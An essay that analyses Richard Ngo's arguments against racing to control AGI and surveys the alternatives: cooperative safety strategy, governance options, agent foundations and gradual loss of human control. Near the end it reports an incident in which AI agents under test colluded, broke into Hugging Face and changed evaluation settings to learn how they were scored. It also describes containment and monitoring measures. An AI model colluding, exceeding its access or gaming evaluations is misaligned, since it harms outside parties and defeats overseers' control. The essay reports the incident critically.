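Mistakes in the two cases also have different consequences. A lab that improves its security too early wastes some money, but a field that gives up its slow research because of a deadline may not be able to restart it in time. Racing to build AGI first is more like the second case, because it is expensive, hard to reverse and dangerous if the company is wrong. The advantage of winning also depends on what the AI can do when it arrives, so a company that gives a date as its reason to hurry should be able to say what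 it expects to have by then.

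## What could people do other than try to control AGI first?

Ngo was already looking for answers to this question in 2024, while he still worked at OpenAI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he warned the AI safety community that the way it pursued its goals would turn other people against it.

### The 2024 essay and its critics

Ngo called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its actions tend to increase its power, whatever its members want the power for. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants. Ngo accepted that nobody can achieve anything without some of this, but he thought the community did it more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by results, feel strong urgency and concentrate on persuading elites.

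He also claimed that the world has strong defences against people who seek power. Outsiders can't see motives, and selfish people give unselfish reasons too, so it makes sense to judge a plan by who would end up with more power. Ngo saw these defences in complaints about billionaire donors, in journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, and in the growth of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI models, which anyone can download and change.

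Finally, he claimed that strategies based on gaining power would become riskier. Few people had fought over AI by 2024, because few saw control of it as an important kind of power. Once more people saw it that way, those who are extremely good at winning such fights would join in.

Ngo suggested two remedies. The first was legitimacy, which meant informing the public and building mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated even if AGI arrives. The second was to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are generally competent, since events would make them worry soon enough. He later added a third point, which he thought might be the most important. People who believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well will try to control others because those others might ruin the plan. When this backfires, they worry more and try to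 get even more control. The June post describes the same loop, but there people want to control RSI.

Readers first complained that Ngo hadn't mentioned he worked at OpenAI. He added a note, but one critic pointed out that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to stop OpenAI from gaining more power than any company in history. Ngo had written that everyone already knows companies seek power. His conflict of interest was a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it matters less now because he has kept making the argument since he left and has used it to criticize OpenAI too.

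Other readers disputed Ngo's claim that AI safety seeks power more than movements such as the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society do. Nobody had measured this, and Ngo gave only reasons to expect it. Some thought the definition of power-seeking was too broad, since someone who asks the US government to ban dangerous AI gains almost no power personally. Ngo replied that most proposals for regulation would make AI safety people the judges of which models to allow. His reply applies to a regulator staffed by AI safety experts, but much less to a flat ban.

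They also disagreed about what caused the backlash. One critic expected accelerationists to fight the safety community whatever it did, because the two groups want opposite things. Ngo thought safety advocates had given them an enemy by opposing open-source models and supporting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Otherwise, he thought, the accelerationists would have remained a scattered group of anonymous accounts. He had seen accelerationist flags that said "come and take it", referring to GPUs.

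A reviewer later gave *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* a score of zero. The reviewer didn't dispute its facts, but thought American politics would polarise any subject that became important enough, however politely its advocates behaved. In the reviewer's view, unless the voting system changed, advocates would have to choose between getting attention and avoiding a partisan fight. If that is right, legitimacy is still worth having but won't protect the AI safety community from backlash.

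Later evidence gives Ngo's advice some support. Leicht, in *The Flood*, warns that political money that arrives too narrowly and visibly "galvanises opponents, raises suspicion, and invites pushback". Heavy spending by the AI industry has led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. Open persuasion has done better in Britain. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. It reached politicians with cold emails and the public with advertisements. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and backing the campaign required little of them, but ControlAI won their support without a position in government or a stake in a lab.

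Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. A broader movement would probably also have different goals. People who join because they fear for their jobs may not care about recursive self-improvement, and the current leaders would have to share decisions with them. By Ngo's standard, giving up that control would help make the movement legitimate.

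One critic noticed a weakness in the advice about competence at the time. As AI improves, anyone who still dismisses the danger is more likely to be bad at judging evidence, so worry and competence are related. Ngo agreed, but thought that people who take the danger seriously tend to be good with abstract ideas and bad at acting in complicated, fast-moving situations.

### When safety research is part of the race

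By the summer of 2026, Ngo no longer trusted safety research, the obvious alternative to racing to control AGI. In his LessWrong essay series *What just happened?*, he argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend, had become hard to tell apart from research that makes AI more capable.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he had worked on with Leike. Its inventors hoped it would be a first step towards supervising AI that is more capable than people. It also made language models much nicer to use. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. A researcher told Ngo that ChatGPT was "WebGPT minus the Web", referring to an earlier project whose supporters had argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest.

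Christiano, who helped develop the method, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Another researcher told Ngo that the small model's advantage was probably exaggerated, because it had been trained to please the same raters. So the method may have mattered less than Ngo thinks. But he has good grounds for saying that people who described their work as safety research built important parts of the first successful chatbot.

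They often defended this work with the idea of an "overhang". If researchers leave easy improvements undiscovered while chips pile up, someone may later find them all at once and cause a sudden jump, so it may be safer to find them now. The argument can hold if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits progress later. Ngo objects that people in the community found a reason to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, always assuming that some other input would limit progress. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps".

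He concluded that the community had lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds. He mostly proposed a set of habits instead. He thinks people should choose as if they were choosing for many others in the same position, which would rule out joining a race on the grounds that somebody else will run it anyway. They should say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. They should also sometimes give up money, prestige or power. MIRI, for instance, kept its research private by default in case it helped people build more capable AI. The independent researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step, more than a year before it became common, but did not publicise it.

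Jan Kulveit, who leads the research group ACS, said his group had tried something similar. At a retreat in early 2023, they discussed several ways to make language models better at long tasks, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. They published nothing about these ideas and went back to theory. The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, because it got no credit for ideas it hadn't published. Kulveit added that Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity, has an audience partly because he first joined OpenAI. If Kokotajlo had been more cautious, he would have stayed out, and few people would have heard of him.

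Ngo answered that he was trying to improve a few leaders rather than the average person. That makes his plan more realistic, but the plan depends on donors and employers who will support people for choosing not to do certain things.

*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to Ngo from September 2026, objects that good habits achieve little without law, money and political power. Insurers can charge more for dangerous activities, and people from the nuclear and biotechnology industries know how to regulate catastrophic risks. The reply argues that even a flawed regulator has more effect than a blog post by someone with excellent norms. It also says that Ngo identifies the community's political naivety and then repeats it. The criticism is strongest for companies like xAI, whose leaders have shown little interest in what LessWrong considers honourable, and weaker for Anthropic, where many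 employees care a great deal about it.

### The people Ngo makes exceptions for

In the June post, Ngo praises several people who he thinks can still imagine a future that doesn't depend on controlling RSI. The most surprising is David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, a company known for generating images from text.

On 17 June, about a day before Ngo's post, Holz unveiled a full-body ultrasound scanner. The Next Web's *Midjourney says its new full-body scanner beats an MRI* (2026) reported that the company had never built hardware and had no clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Holz says the scanner barely uses AI. Midjourney plans to open a spa in San Francisco around it by the end of 2027. According to Latent Space, its long-term goal is 50,000 scanners and up to a billion scans a month. Reaching a billion would require each machine to scan someone roughly every two minutes,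 day and night.

The plan may well fail, but it is not a plan to control AGI. Holz can pursue it because of how he built the company. Midjourney has no outside investors and is funded by subscriptions of $10 to $120 a month, the Miami Herald reported. The frontier labs need billions of dollars from people who expect a return, so their leaders would struggle to copy Holz even if they had his imagination. Contrary Research notes that he has also described Midjourney's users as a "hive mind of people, super-powered with technology", a picture in which AI adds to what a crowd of people can do.

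If RSI came soon, the scanner would have almost no effect on who controlled RSI. AI might quickly design a better scanner, though somebody would still have to manufacture it and test it on patients. If RSI takes 15 years or never comes, cheap scans could save many lives in the meantime.

Ngo also praises researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for anything, human or machine, to have goals and make decisions. One of its best-known results concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The result covers a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

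A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves the apparent circularity. If a formal system can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be "both programs cooperate". If *P* were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate too, making *P* true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*, and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects can't exploit them, because there is no proof that it will cooperate.

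In *What just happened?*, Ngo calls agent foundations the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote, because it consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. He hopes to use its theories to align the neural networks that companies are already building. One commenter, whose earlier work led to the cooperation result, sees little connection between agent foundations and aligning these networks, and considers agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another thinks intelligence is too complicated for theories as simple as those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. He concedes that some fields have stayed messy, so these examples show that a simple theory is possible but not that it is likely.

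The history of agent foundations is awkward for Ngo's argument. Wei Dai, an early contributor to LessWrong, pointed out that MIRI, the field's main home, once planned to build a self-improving AI itself with a small team. The theory was the first step in a plan to control recursive self-improvement. People disagree about how long MIRI kept this plan. Ngo argues that the plan at least failed gracefully, because MIRI got stuck on the theory and never got as far as spending a lot of money on computers.

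Human theorists would probably run out of time if RSI came within two or three years. They could ask AI to do the work, but Ngo distrusts that approach. He worried about a similar plan at Resolution, before the company withdrew its job offer, because an AI that can do alignment research can almost certainly do capabilities research too. So for now, agent foundations makes the most sense to people who share his longer timelines.

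Anna Salamon, whom Ngo also praises, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on how to think and make decisions. If RSI came soon, her teaching would matter only if some of her students were making the important decisions. Over a longer period, better judgement might spread to many others.

Davidad is the online name of David Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. In its design, people write a mathematical model of part of the world and the limits an AI must respect there. The AI must then supply a proof that its plan stays within those limits, and a simple program checks the proof. Rapid progress in AI would help with the proofs, which models now produce very well. But people would still have to describe the world correctly, because a proof about a power grid is of little use if the model of the grid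 leaves out the people who work there.

Ngo gives no surname for Sahil, but he may mean a researcher who writes on LessWrong about "live theory", the idea that AI could adapt a concept to each new situation so that people don't have to define it in a formula beforehand. Such tools would depend on AI becoming more capable, but not on anyone getting it first.

Several of these people therefore work on AI safety, and at least two of their projects respond to the possibility of superintelligence. Unlike the labs, these people don't need to own the most powerful AI to succeed, though none of them could stop somebody else from building it.

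### Has AI made people more powerful?

In the June post, Ngo claims that AI has so far raised "peak human agency", which seems to mean the most a single person can achieve. He has long thought that technology extends the reach of talented people. For example, an engineer at Google can improve a product for a billion people with one change.

There is good evidence for the claim. People who can't program now use AI to design, write and distribute apps. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising strong models with weak ones, Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers, using $18,000 of computing. An individual with a well-chosen question and a similar budget can now pay for research that once required a team.

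However, much of this power depends on access that companies or governments can cut off. When US export controls took Fable offline in June, its users lost the abilities it had given them. Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep it, but the best models belong to a few companies, which use even better ones internally before anyone else can. The people with the most agency in 2026 may therefore be researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which case Ngo's claim is true partly because of the concentration of power he fears.

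A rise in the peak can also hide a fall in people's share of influence. Suppose that people do 100 units of work that shape the world, and machines acting without instructions do 10. People then account for 91% of the total. If AI makes every person ten times as effective, while the work of independent machines grows a thousandfold, people do 1,000 units and machines 10,000. Everyone can do more than ever before, yet people's share has fallen to 9%. (The numbers are invented.)

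Kulveit and several colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity could lose control gradually, without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and each replacement can look sensible at the time. A company that puts AI in charge of purchasing saves money. But once its suppliers, bank and regulator also hand decisions to AI, it may be hard for anyone to understand or change what they do together.

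The argument gives Ngo some support, because a gradual loss of control doesn't depend on RSI, and a person who thinks only about RSI would miss the danger. But it also means we can infer little about the next ten years from the rise in peak agency so far. The early stages of such a loss would look much like the present, with individuals delighted by how much they can do.

Some effective altruists have already widened their agenda to include such problems. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes more work on the concentration of human power, the character of AI systems, and AI that persuades people or damages their ability to know what is true. This broader agenda is considerably better than thinking only about takeover, but it still treats every problem as part of a transition to a world after AGI, so Ngo would probably still consider it too focused on AGI.

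### Which kinds of governance are control by another route?

Whether Ngo is right that governance is another way of seizing control depends on which danger people have in mind. Some fear anarchy, in which AI lets any small group make a biological weapon, so their natural remedy is central control. Others fear that a few people or a few AIs will end up running everything, and they want to spread power out. A measure that reduces one of these dangers can easily make the other worse.

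In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI development. *FLI report policymaking in the pause* lists its seven recommendations for what governments should do in that time, and Ngo's criticism fits some of them much better than others. If a national AI agency also decided who may use large amounts of computing power, it could veto any big training run. But making companies liable for the harm their AI causes gives power to the people harmed, through ordinary courts, and a standard for labelling AI-generated content gives hardly anyone control over AI development.

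Other proposals are just as varied:

| Option | Who gains power over others | If RSI came soon |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty to halt development | The governments that enforce it | Could prevent it, if they agreed in time |
| National licences for large training runs | One regulator | Could slow labs in that country |
| Tool AI only | Whoever defines and enforces the limit | Could prevent it, if every country complied |
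| Liability for harm | Injured people and the courts | Mostly too late, though fear of damages might make labs careful |
| Defensive technology | Possible victims, and firms that sell protection | Useful if the defences were already in place |
| AI as normal technology | Existing institutions | Would probably fail |

Keep The Future Human proposes "Tool AI", which it defines as AI that people can control and use, rather than a rival or replacement for them. It argues that such AI could give humanity almost everything it wants without AGI. A program that finds new drugs could be extremely good at its job without being able to run a company or act for months on its own. But someone would have to decide when a tool had become too general, and then stop people from building it. Keep The Future Human itself lists the concentration of power as a real concern.

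The last row refers to a view that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in 2025. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public services take a long time to reorganise around new technology. They would rather make society resilient and regulate particular uses of AI than try to control superintelligence. Under this plan, nobody tries to control AGI first. But the plan relies on institutions having time to respond, which they wouldn't have in a fast intelligence explosion.

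The options least open to Ngo's criticism therefore tend to be the weakest if RSI is near, so the disagreement about timelines can't be avoided. Someone who expects RSI in two years can understand every alternative in the table and still choose a treaty, without any lack of imagination.

Ngo is less hostile to pauses than the June post might suggest. In *What just happened?* he is more excited about the groups campaigning to pause or stop AI than about the rest of the alignment community, because those groups have shown courage. But he doubts that they can reliably tell a pause that spreads power from one that leads towards dictatorship. He also rejects the argument, which he attributes to Carl Shulman, that an early pause would waste political will needed later. He distrusts such reasoning because people have used it so often to justify carrying on.

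Checks could make the dangerous versions of AI governance less likely. A treaty could expire unless several parliaments renewed it, and its inspectors could be allowed to examine models but not use them. Ngo has argued that the more AI matters, the more its rules should resemble a constitution, with checks that both sides of politics can trust. If he still believes that, he should stop objecting to governance in general and judge each proposal by its checks.

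He also sees promise in d/acc, the name Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gives to speeding up defensive technology such as secure software and early detection of epidemics. In *What just happened?*, Ngo considers this approach fairly robust but warns that people could talk themselves into making viruses more dangerous to study them, or into banning open-source models. In AI governance, he thinks the only result reliable enough to plan towards is justified trust between rivals, such as the US and China or the leading labs.

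*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* disputes this. It quotes Ngo's criticism of *AI 2040*, a scenario that takes a race between the US and China as given and looks for ways to make it safer. Ngo thinks this makes racing look normal and trust look naive. The paper replies that the US and the Soviet Union did race, and signed their first nuclear test ban only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The example is less discouraging than it sounds, because the ban on testing in the atmosphere lasted even though the two countries were still enemies and kept building weapons for decades. They didn't need much trust, because each could detect the other's explosions. A large training run is harder to detect, so the US and China would need more trust or better inspections.

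### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed were isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to get into the company's own research computers and change the evaluation's settings.

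OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Gao's objection that concern about AGI remains essential looks stronger after it, and none of the people Ngo praises had anything ready that would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI needed reliable isolation and monitoring, the sort of work that people worried about losing control of AI have urged labs to do for years.

But the incident also supports Ngo's suspicion of anyone who says they should build the most powerful AI because they will control it best. OpenAI could not contain its models during a test meant to measure how dangerous they were. A lab gains nothing by winning the race to RSI if it can't control the result.

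Outsiders like Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, have the most to gain from liability and defensive technology. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. If the state wins, OpenAI may have to pay or change its practices, but no official would gain control of its models. A lawsuit four months after the event would have been useless against a superintelligence, but it could give every lab a reason to be more careful with agents that break into computers to find out how a test is marked.

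### What OpenAI's pauses cost it

OpenAI then paused some of its work, which its critics had often said a lab would never do. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI wrote in November that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models constantly look for weaknesses in their own containment. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model has to pass one review before staff can use it and another before the public can.

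These decisions count against the idea that people at the labs can't imagine doing anything except continuing. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI can choose something other than racing. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the first covered only some of the company's training. A lab with a three-month lead that made no progress for 25 days would lose a little over a quarter of that lead. OpenAI also began training its next, more powerful model only ten days after announcing the first pause. It used the pauses to get better control of its models, which a company would want whether it was racing or not.

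A pause that let a rival overtake OpenAI would be much stronger evidence. Few companies would risk being overtaken by pausing alone, so the practical question is whether they could pause together. Christiano's call for the labs to stop improving their algorithms has the same difficulty. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* suggests that the labs could have agreed years ago on one set of tests, run by an independent body. When any model passed a certain score, every company that had signed would stop training more capable models until it met conditions they had all accepted in advance.

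Instead, each lab wrote its own promise and decided when it would apply. OpenAI's charter promises to help a careful rival, typically once that rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider how much risk a release adds to what other companies' models already pose, so a reckless competitor can make releases easier for everyone to justify. A company could fully keep either promise while the others carried on as before.

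A joint pledge would also have had to include companies outside the safety community's influence. In July 2024, Meta's best open model was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone had stopped at either time, Meta or xAI could have taken the lead within months. The signatories would have needed the law, or strong public pressure, to get the others to join. Ngo's habits of integrity might lead a lab to sign such a pledge, but would not be enough to make Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg keep it.
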